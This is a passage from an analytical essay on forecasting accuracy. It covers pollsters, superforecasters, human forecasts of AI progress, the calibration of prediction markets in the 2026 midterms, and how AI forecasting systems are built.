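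These checks cut the wait to a few campaigns or nothing, but they can only rule out bad forecasts, not prove skill. A forecast that stays at 50% every day satisfies the martingale condition perfectly. A model's forecasts can also change sensibly from day to day even if the polls it relies on all share the same bias. Grimmer and colleagues accept that such criteria eliminate psychics and "prescient barn animals", but they think disputes between serious forecasters come down to judgments that only outcomes could settle.

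### Is AtlasIntel good or lucky?

The same question arises with pollsters. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports that AtlasIntel, which recruits its respondents online, had an average error of 1.5 points in 2024. That made it the top-rated pollster in Silver Bulletin's database. In 2026 its final poll had Democrats winning the House vote by 14.1 points, almost exactly the margin that Morris later projected.

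Many firms compete, so some are likely to do well twice in a row by luck. The Washington Examiner reports that the polling company ActiVote ranked 136 pollsters after the 2024 election and put AtlasIntel first. Suppose all 136 are equally good, and their luck in one election doesn't affect their luck in the next. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of finishing in the top tenth in both elections. On average, 1.4 firms would do so, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one would.

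A stricter standard changes the answer. There is a 29% chance that luck would put at least one firm in the top twentieth both times, but a less than 1% chance that it would put the same firm first both times. AtlasIntel's exact rank in 2026 therefore matters, and the rankings differ. Rothschild notes that AtlasIntel itself produced the ranking of House polls that put it first. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters in six close Senate races and put AtlasIntel second, with an average error of 2.4 points against 2.1 for The New York Times and Siena. By luck alone, a firm would finish in the top two of five 40% of the time.

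AtlasIntel's 124 polls in 2024 don't settle the matter either. They used the same firm's methods and covered the same election, so they count as far fewer than 124 independent tests.

One good reason to think AtlasIntel had more than luck is that a constant lean can't explain its success. Most polls were too Democratic in 2024 and too Republican in 2026, so a firm that always leaned Republican would have looked very accurate in 2024 and poor in 2026. This seems to have happened to InsiderAdvantage and Emerson. ActiVote ranked them second and seventh in 2024, but they came fourth and last in Stevenson's comparison, with average errors of 4.9 and 7.2 points. In four of the six Senate races, AtlasIntel was slightly too favorable to Democrats, while most pollsters were too favorable to Republicans.

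A pollster's other results should count too. FiveThirtyEight named AtlasIntel the most accurate pollster of 2020, according to *GOP gets midterm warning from most accurate pollster* (Plummer, 2025). But AtlasIntel's last poll of New Jersey's 2025 race for governor had the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, ahead by 1 point (Wildstein, 2025, *N.J. governor's race is a dead heat, new poll shows*), and she won by 13. John Zogby Strategies' final poll had her ahead by 12, according to the firm's own *Following a Tradition Since 1996*. By January 2026, The Washington Post ranked first in Silver's ratings of more than 500 pollsters, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026).

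Suppose one pollster in 20 is better than the rest and finishes in the top tenth 30% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. After two such finishes, the odds that a firm is one of the better ones are nine times higher, which raises the probability from 5% to 32%. Counting 2020 as a third would raise it to 59%, and the 12-point miss in New Jersey would lower it again. AtlasIntel is a reasonable bet to be better than average, but its record can't prove it.

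FiveThirtyEight's history is a reason for caution. Sean Westwood, one of Grimmer's co-authors, told Gelman that people deferred to the site in 2016 because it had done well in 2008 and 2012.

### Skill that nobody can demonstrate

A forecaster who could reduce the typical error in the predicted margin from 4 points to 3 would be remarkable. One may already exist, but because presidential elections happen only every four years, it might take more than a century of results to identify them.

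Even the forecaster with the best record may have been lucky rather than skilled. Suppose 99 forecasters are right 75% of the time and one is right 85% of the time, and all of them predict independently. After ten elections, or 40 years, five or six of the 75% forecasters will typically have a perfect record, while the 85% forecaster has only a 20% chance of one. Someone who picks a forecaster with a perfect record will therefore most likely get one of the 75% forecasters.

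Training an AI system on election results has the same problem. Training adjusts a model towards forecasts that would have scored better on the known outcomes, so in effect it chooses among an enormous number of possible forecasters. If 600 elections are too few to reliably tell an 89% forecaster from an 85% one, a few dozen are too few to reliably improve a model's accuracy by the same amount. Training on the same elections thousands of times adds no new outcomes, and the model may simply learn patterns that were due to chance.

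Grimmer and colleagues note that developers in finance and machine learning can evaluate similar models on billions of observations. An AI system could likewise learn from many questions that resolve quickly, and contests between people and AI systems use many questions for the same reason. Such training might make the system much better at forecasting presidential elections, but almost all the evidence for that improvement would have to come from questions about other subjects.

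## What have superforecasters shown they can do?

Most of what researchers know about good forecasters comes from tournaments with large numbers of questions that resolve quickly.

### From experts to superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock saw highly respected analysts disagree fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he wondered what their expertise was worth (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He asked 284 experts for the probabilities of political and economic events and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

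The questions had a fixed set of answers. For example, a review of long-range forecasting by the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy cites a question about whether a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so Tetlock could compare the experts with chance. On average, the experts barely beat chance, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue.

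In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The volunteers gave probabilities on questions such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

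After each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters*. It put the first group, about 60 people, into teams of about a dozen.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project's combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

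Their lead was also too consistent over hundreds of questions to be explained by luck. The correlation between volunteers' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation alone would keep only about a quarter of them there. The elite teams probably explain part of the difference, because superforecasters shared information and questioned each other's reasoning.

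### Does intelligence explain their success?

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues looked for what good forecasters had in common, using data on 743 volunteers and 199 questions. The table combines their results with figures from *Superforecasting*.

| Factor | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Correlation of about 0.2 |
| Updating forecasts often | Correlation of nearly 0.5 |
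| About an hour of training in probability | About 10% more accurate |
| Working in a team | About 23% more accurate |

The project assigned training and teams at random, so the differences in accuracy are good evidence that both helped. Intelligence and updating were only correlated with accuracy. People who updated their forecasts did better partly because they had seen more recent news when they returned to a question.

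Intelligence alone explains only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between volunteers. But most volunteers were bright, which makes any correlation with intelligence look smaller than it would in the whole population. Ordinary volunteers scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70% of the public, and superforecasters scored higher than about 80%. We can infer little from this narrow range about a forecaster far more intelligent than any of them.

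### Less noise, less bias and more information

Superforecasters could be more accurate because they know more, lean less in one direction or make less erratic judgments. Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers separated these possibilities in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021).

Their model represents everything that determines an event as a single number, *Z\**, and the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. A forecaster sees only an imperfect reading of this number, *Z*, and turns it into a probability. Three quantities describe the reading:

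- *Bias* is the average gap between *Z* and *Z\** across all the questions. A forecaster who habitually expects too much change has this kind of bias.
- *Information* is the covariance of *Z* and *Z\**, which measures how closely the reading follows the truth.
- *Noise* is the rest of the variance of *Z*, which has nothing to do with the truth.

The researchers estimated noise, bias and information from the forecasts and the outcomes. They then calculated how much ordinary forecasters' Brier scores would improve if they matched superforecasters on one of these at a time. Roughly half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a quarter from less bias and a quarter from more information. The project had designed its training to reduce bias, but the training worked mostly by reducing noise.

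Reducing noise helps much less when all forecasters rely on the same biased evidence. If a forecaster misreads the polls by 2 points in a random direction, and the polls share an error of 3 points, the typical total error is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points. A forecaster with no noise would still be off by 3 points, an improvement of only 17%. If the shared error were 1 point, removing the noise would cut the total error by more than half, from 2.2 points to 1. Averaging many ordinary people's forecasts also removes most of their independent noise, so a superforecaster beats the crowd's average by less than they beat a typical member of the crowd.

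Superforecasters' smaller bias isn't evidence that they can correct biased polls either. The model measures a forecaster's average lean over many questions, the sort of error that becomes visible when outcomes are frequent. A polling error that favors Democrats in one election and Republicans in another nearly averages out, so the model would classify most of it as missing information or as noise that forecasters share.

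The remaining quarter came from more information. That information would help if it were about the polls' bias, as Morris's warning before the 2026 midterms was. But superforecasters mostly worked from public news, and they can't learn from it how people who refuse to answer polls will vote.

These shares are also averages over the tournament's questions. There have been too few elections to estimate them for presidential forecasts, where the information share could be larger or close to zero.

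### How far ahead can they see?

Most Good Judgment Project forecasts were made only one to six months ahead. In an unpublished analysis described by Open Philanthropy, ordinary volunteers forecasting about 375 days before a question closed were on the right side of 50% no more often than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but we can't tell from the tournament whether it does.

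Open Philanthropy looked for evidence about forecasts at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of old predictions, but found it hard to learn much from them. Many of the predictions were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counted as reliable. A 1967 forecast gave an exact figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but later sources gave different figures for the true number.

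Few past forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. Someone who was right 90% of the time may just have made easy predictions. A well-designed experiment would solve these problems but take at least ten years to produce a result.

Tetlock's early study comes closest to such an experiment. He asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but almost none of the longest ones had reached their target dates by 2005, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. He later wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy checked the figures and found a smaller decline than it had expected from that description.

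Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on the longer forecasts, specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. So some long-range skill is possible, at least where the process is stable.

### What happened when superforecasters predicted AI?

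AI progress is as sparse and shifting as elections are, although forecasters can check test scores along the way.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Four of the resolved questions were about AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

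| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in carbon capture. They predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' prediction of 0.60 million was even further off. Correcting for the AI errors by assuming that technology always moves faster than forecasters expect would have made the climate forecasts worse.

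Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters did better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

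The tournament also tested whether people who were more accurate on short-term questions held different beliefs about long-term risks, such as human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-term records can't settle who is right about those risks.

The superforecasters did come to agree more with each other about advanced AI. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42% during the tournament, while the spread of experts' estimates roughly tripled. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, and experts gave 9%. Forecasters can agree closely and still share an error, as happened with the 2024 polls.

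### Did later forecasts do better?

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly collects forecasts from more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared his own and others' forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
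|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability, in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

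Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

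LEAP asked its panel a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2030. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of this happening that year.

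On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

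The forecasters gave a 5% chance to something that happened twice within about five months. Their forecast has a Brier score of 0.95², or about 0.90. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

LEAP's forecasts are harder to score because of the question's exact wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he read "solved" as requiring the Clay Institute's approval, which can't come until at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030.

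In early December 2026 the prizes were still unclaimed, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*. Mayland's 2% forecast will probably earn an excellent score, even though AI solved two of the problems well before the deadline. He predicted well how the question would resolve, which isn't the same as predicting what AI would do.

### Why were the forecasts too low?

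Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters' misses on AI need a special explanation. Good forecasters sometimes have bad luck, and the AI questions are strongly related, so one unexpected advance that makes models better at math, reading and programming can cause forecasters to miss many of them. If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions.

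Correlation between the outcomes can't fully explain the misses. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so to be consistent they could have given all four outcomes together at most a 2.3% chance, however closely related the outcomes were. If their forecasts were sound, they were quite unlucky in that tournament alone, and the forecasts from 2024, 2025 and 2026 also turned out too low. Bad luck is still possible, because the later misses may partly reflect the same surprise, but it isn't the most convincing explanation.

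Forecasters may also have relied too much on *base rates*, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in about 25 years, a rate of about 4% a year. That is close to the 5% that forecasters gave AI in 2026, though they may have reached it another way. Mayland considered an even lower rate, because the seven problems were on average about 100 years old and only one had been solved.

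Base rates work well on most tournament questions, because governments usually survive and borders rarely change. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere (2023) warned that people who forecast short-term events may learn to expect slower change, a habit that could mislead them over longer periods. Tournaments that reward accuracy on questions about the next few months may select people with this habit.

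But the habit isn't unique to superforecasters. The LEAP experts gave the same 20% chance, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were even further off. AI forecasters made the same mistake about 2026. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has argued that machines look backward when data are sparse and conditions are changing (quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*), but the human forecasts of AI progress had the same weakness.

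Mayland's forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median, mainly because he gave some weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that his company might be about a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. A different company solved one about 20 months later. No base rate reflected Hassabis's estimate, but forecasters had reason to be wary of it, since company leaders benefit from optimism about their products. Todd found, though, that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the period he examined.

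The process also changed. Todd says AI progress sped up after 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the slow and fast trends. As with the two worlds that produce the same poll, the midpoint is a sensible estimate but will be wrong whichever trend continues.

The tournament's three benchmark questions were about scores in 2024, so a change in 2024 can't explain why the forecasts from 2022 were already too low. Todd also blames some of his misses on an error of reasoning. He hadn't fully appreciated that progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A better reasoner could have avoided that mistake with the same data.

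The most plausible explanation is that forecasters relied on base rates while the pace of change increased. Relying on the past leads to small errors while a process is stable and large ones when it speeds up, and forecasters can't be sure whether it is speeding up until more results arrive. On AI benchmarks, those results come within months. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

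Raising every AI forecast would risk the kind of overcorrection that may have hurt pollsters in 2026. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated how fast AI would advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

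A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks may not carry over to other questions about AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions, including that chatbots would develop into agents, held up well, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo thinks politics, geopolitics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and extending a trend line is much less useful for predicting these.

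## How well calibrated are prediction markets?

Forecasting tournaments identify superforecasters by their records, while anyone with money can bet in a prediction market, and those who bet the most have the most influence on its forecasts. The best-known markets are Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Kalshi handled more than $2.5 billion of election trades in the 2026 cycle, up from $1.3 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026).

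### From a price to a probability

A contract on either exchange pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying the contract for 70 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) notes, citing earlier work by Manski, that the market price doesn't have to match traders' average belief. Suppose all traders bet the same amount, and 70% of them think an event has a 71% chance while the rest think it has a 10% chance. At a price of 70 cents, the first group spends 70% of the money on "yes" contracts at 70 cents each, and the second spends 30% of the money on "no" contracts at 30 cents each. Both groups buy the same number of contracts, so the market balances at that price, although the average belief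 is only about 53%.

Researchers need outcomes to check whether a 70-cent price means a 70% chance. To draw a *calibration curve*, they group contracts by price, work out what share of each group paid $1, and plot that share against the price. If the prices are well calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. If 70-cent contracts pay 80% of the time and 30-cent contracts pay 20%, the prices are underconfident, meaning too close to 50 cents.

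Le summarizes each curve with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

logit(actual chance) = *a* + *b* × logit(price)

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the prices are perfectly calibrated. If *a* is 0 but *b* is above 1, the prices are not extreme enough, and if *b* is below 1, they are too extreme.

### What do hundreds of millions of trades show?

Le analyzed 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The table converts his values of *b* for Kalshi into the actual chance that a contract priced at 70 cents pays out, assuming *a* is zero.

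| Subject | 3–6 hours before the market closes | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 73% | 76% |

In the last week before the outcome, prices for sports, crypto and finance were close to the actual chances. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every point before the outcome. Weather prices were too extreme in the final hours, perhaps because traders overreacted to weather forecasts.

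Underconfident prices are one form of the *favorite-longshot bias*, in which unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply and likely ones happen more often. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, measured it by what bettors would have earned by holding their contracts until the markets resolved. Their data cover 588 million Polymarket trades and include 591,187 markets that had resolved by March 2026. In politics, contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 46 cents per dollar bet, while those bought for 90 cents or more earned 1.4 cents.

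Small errors in probability can cause large losses for bettors. If 5-cent contracts pay out 4% of the time, the price is wrong by only one percentage point, but buyers lose a fifth of their money on average. Across all subjects, Polymarket's longshots were overpriced by about 0.2 percentage points and its favorites underpriced by about 0.8.

The size of the bias also depends on how researchers weight the data. Across all subjects, bets on longshots lost 19% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled every dollar, though the uncertainty was so large that the true figure could be zero. The bets lost 6% when each contract had equal weight, but gained 4% when the researchers grouped related contracts, such as those on different candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight. In politics, the bias appeared with both pooled dollars and equally weighted contracts, while sports didn't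 show the usual pattern.

Millions of trades contain much less evidence than they seem to, because many are bets on the same event. When Le allowed for this, his standard errors became about 50 times as large, as if he had 1/2,500 as many trades. His main test of political prices on Kalshi uses only 850 events.

Even those events are not independent. The data from both exchanges include only one presidential election, in 2024, when the markets favored Trump and he won all seven swing states. Prices on Electoral College contracts were among the most underconfident. If Trump had narrowly lost those states, political prices would have looked less underconfident, and perhaps overconfident. Polymarket's prices show the same underconfidence as Kalshi's, but this is weak confirmation because both exchanges covered the same election. Prices were also underconfident in most other kinds of political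 contract, including those on governors and the mayor of New York, so the 2024 presidential election probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Thirty markets that rely on the same polls

Suppose one party leads narrowly in 30 states, traders in every state rely on the same polls, and a contract that pays out if the party wins a given state costs 70 cents in each. If the only possible error is one that all the polls share, the party will win all 30 states in 70% of elections and lose all 30 in the rest.

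After one election, the calibration curve will show that 70-cent contracts pay out either 100% or 0% of the time. Over many elections, the figure will approach 70%. At one election every two years, 100 elections would take 200 years. Even then, the figure would typically be off by about 5 points, because 3,000 contracts on those elections would provide only 100 independent tests.

In reality, each state also has some error of its own. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for the shared error in the margin and 2 points for each state's own error. If every leader is ahead by 1.9 points, each still has a 70% chance of winning.

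| Number of leaders who win | If errors were independent | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 8% of elections | 51% |
| 18 to 24 | 84% | 17% |
| 17 or fewer | 8% | 31% |

In both cases, 21 of the 30 leaders win on average. With the shared error, however, a result close to 21 is unusual, and buying all 30 contracts would do little to spread a trader's risk.

The prices in this example are perfectly calibrated because the traders know how large polling errors tend to be, even though they don't know which way the polls will miss. If the error is entirely shared, a trader who knew its direction would price all 30 contracts near $1 before the good nights and near zero before the bad ones. Those prices would also be perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score would be about 0, compared with 0.21 for prices of 70 cents. A calibration curve therefore can't show whether traders have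 detected a shared bias.

A calibration curve for a whole exchange can also hide very poor forecasts on an election night. Politics makes up only 4% of the resolved markets in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data. If 30 political contracts priced at 70 cents all lost, but 10,000 other contracts at that price paid out 70% of the time, the curve would still show a payout rate of 69.8%.

### How did the markets do in 2026?

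The table shows the chances that forecasters gave Democrats just before the midterms. Democrats won both chambers.

| Forecaster | House | Senate | Brier score for the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% | 0.032 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 0.043 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| The Economist | 92–93% | About even | About 0.23 |

These figures come from Morris, who helps run FiftyPlusOne and graded his own forecast in "FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election". The company sells its forecasts, so it benefits from a good grade. Some of its competitors' scores look slightly harsh. Stevenson (2026), in *Final Polls Reveal Democrats' Chances of Flipping the Senate*, reported that VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ gave Democrats 68% and 65%, which would earn scores of 0.10 and 0.12, but Morris gave both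 at least 0.13.

The Senate scores reflect a single outcome, so they simply rank forecasters by how confident they were in the Democrats. Comparisons of individual races use more outcomes, but they disagree about who did best:

- Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its own superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket.
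- McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, found that Polymarket beat Silver Bulletin's model over 415 House districts, by 0.0249 to 0.0285.

McClure puts Polymarket's lead at about 1.5 standard errors and calls it indecisive. Even 1.5 overstates the evidence, because his method treats the districts as independent when they shared a national polling error.

A New York Times analysis found that prediction markets did no better than election models for most of the race but did better near the end, as polls and forecasts became stale, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The analysis covered only individual races and ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole campaign, according to Morris's *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026).

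Traders don't seem to have noticed that the polls were underestimating Democrats. *Nate Silver Reveals ‘Insane’ Pattern in Final Election Forecasts* (Forster, 2026) reports that Polymarket's prices differed from Silver's model by an average of only 3 points per state. Traders were more skeptical of Democrats than the model was in Iowa, Kansas and Maine, where polls had been wrong before. Democrats then won the Senate races in Iowa, where Polymarket had given them a 43% chance, and Kansas, where it had given them 53%. Traders may have corrected, as some pollsters did, for an old bias just as it reversed. They also failed to predict the Democratic win in South Carolina, where the polls had the Republican ahead.

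Markets made larger errors elsewhere in 2026. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on upsets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, where markets had given the losers chances as high as 90%. In Brazil, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance on the morning of the runoff, which Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won. Traders also appeared wrong about Israel's next prime minister and still disagreed three days after the polls closed.

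A list of upsets can't show that markets are badly calibrated, because even correctly priced favorites sometimes lose. To judge the prices, we would also need to count the favorites who won.

### What can betting add to the polls?

Twenty-two economists argued in *Science* in 2008 that market prices could make poll-based forecasts more accurate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). Research on the Iowa market, which started in 1988, gave their claim some support. It found that the market's prices beat the polls about three-quarters of the time, Ballotpedia reports.

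But a raw poll measures current opinion and isn't meant to be a forecast. Croucher (2026) reports in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* that the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien converted polls into forecasts, and that 87% of the time these beat the Iowa market's prices for picking the winner. They also studied betting on presidential elections back to 1880 and found that once scientific polling began, prices on the eve of an election added nothing to what the polls predicted. In 1948 bettors made Thomas Dewey almost a 9-to-1 favorite, in line with the polls, and he lost. Wlezien notes that this research predates Kalshi and Polymarket, which might do better.

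Advocates' main argument is that traders who are wrong lose money, which should make them more careful and honest than pundits. But the incentive doesn't always work. Johnson points out in *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* that people could still make money by betting on Joe Biden weeks after it was clear that Trump had lost the 2020 election. Correcting a price already close to $1 earns very little and ties up the trader's money until the market pays out.

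Traders can earn much more by predicting a shared polling error. In the example with 30 states, a trader who knew that all the leaders would win could make 43% by buying every contract at 70 cents. If prices still contain such an error on the eve of an election, the most likely reason is that hardly anyone knew its direction. The potential profit encourages traders to look for such errors, but they can't find one that leaves no trace in the available data.

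More trading does not necessarily make prices more accurate. The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, says they tend to be more accurate when people trade more, according to Bloomberg's *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*. But Josh Clinton, who led the review of the 2020 polls, says in the same article that traders often have little information, so a market is "just aggregating vibes". On Polymarket, bets on longshots lost 29 cents per dollar in the markets with the most previous trading, compared with 4 to 7 cents in the rest.

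Markets also react quickly to new evidence. Just before the vote, Polymarket gave the Democrat an 81% chance of becoming governor of Nevada, while Silver's model had the race close to even. Silver suggested that traders were reacting to early-voting data, which his model didn't use. Reacting quickly can remove a bias once evidence of it appears, and it probably helped markets in the final days of the 2026 campaign. But it can't remove a bias from September prices if the first evidence of that bias arrives in November.

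Of these advantages, only private information could remove a bias hidden from the public, and at least one trader must have observed something that others haven't. A trader can pay for that information, as one did in 2024 by commissioning his own polls. Others may already have it through their work, such as political candidates, six of whom Kalshi has suspended for betting on their own races.

But private information can contain the same error as public information. David Crowley won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, although every recent public poll before the vote had Francesca Hong at least 20 points ahead of him and traders on Kalshi gave him less than a 10% chance. The latest poll from Crowley's own side had him 19 points behind, according to Talking Points Memo.

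## How do AI forecasters compare with the best humans?

AI forecasters use much the same public information as superforecasters and traders, but they can research hundreds of questions quickly and cheaply. Researchers can therefore compare AI and human forecasters on far more outcomes than elections provide.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude and a *scaffold*, a program that guides the model through a long research process, as Astral Codex Ten describes. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, explain how they built one at the investment firm Bridgewater. It answers a question in four steps:

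1. Several copies of a language model research the question separately. Each searches a news database and uses what it finds to decide what to search for next.
2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A supervisor model looks for disagreements between the copies, such as different base rates, runs more searches to resolve them and gives its own probability.
4. A formula makes that probability more extreme.

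A single run of a model is unreliable, because it may miss an important article or rely on the wrong base rate. Averaging several runs helps a lot, and Alur and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to improve on the average. When they asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. A model that could also look up the disputed facts beat the average.

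The last step corrects language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. They might give 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. The correction, called *Platt scaling*, uses the same equation that Le fitted to market prices. It mainly multiplies the forecast's log odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. Developers need many resolved questions to choose the constant well. The formula also can't correct errors in the evidence. If every poll overstates the leading candidate's support, the formula will still raise that candidate's forecast chance of winning.

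The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar system from the company Cassi AI. The system splits each question into smaller ones before searching. If the question is whether a company will go public by March, the smaller ones might be whether the company has hired banks and how long regulators usually take. Several different models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

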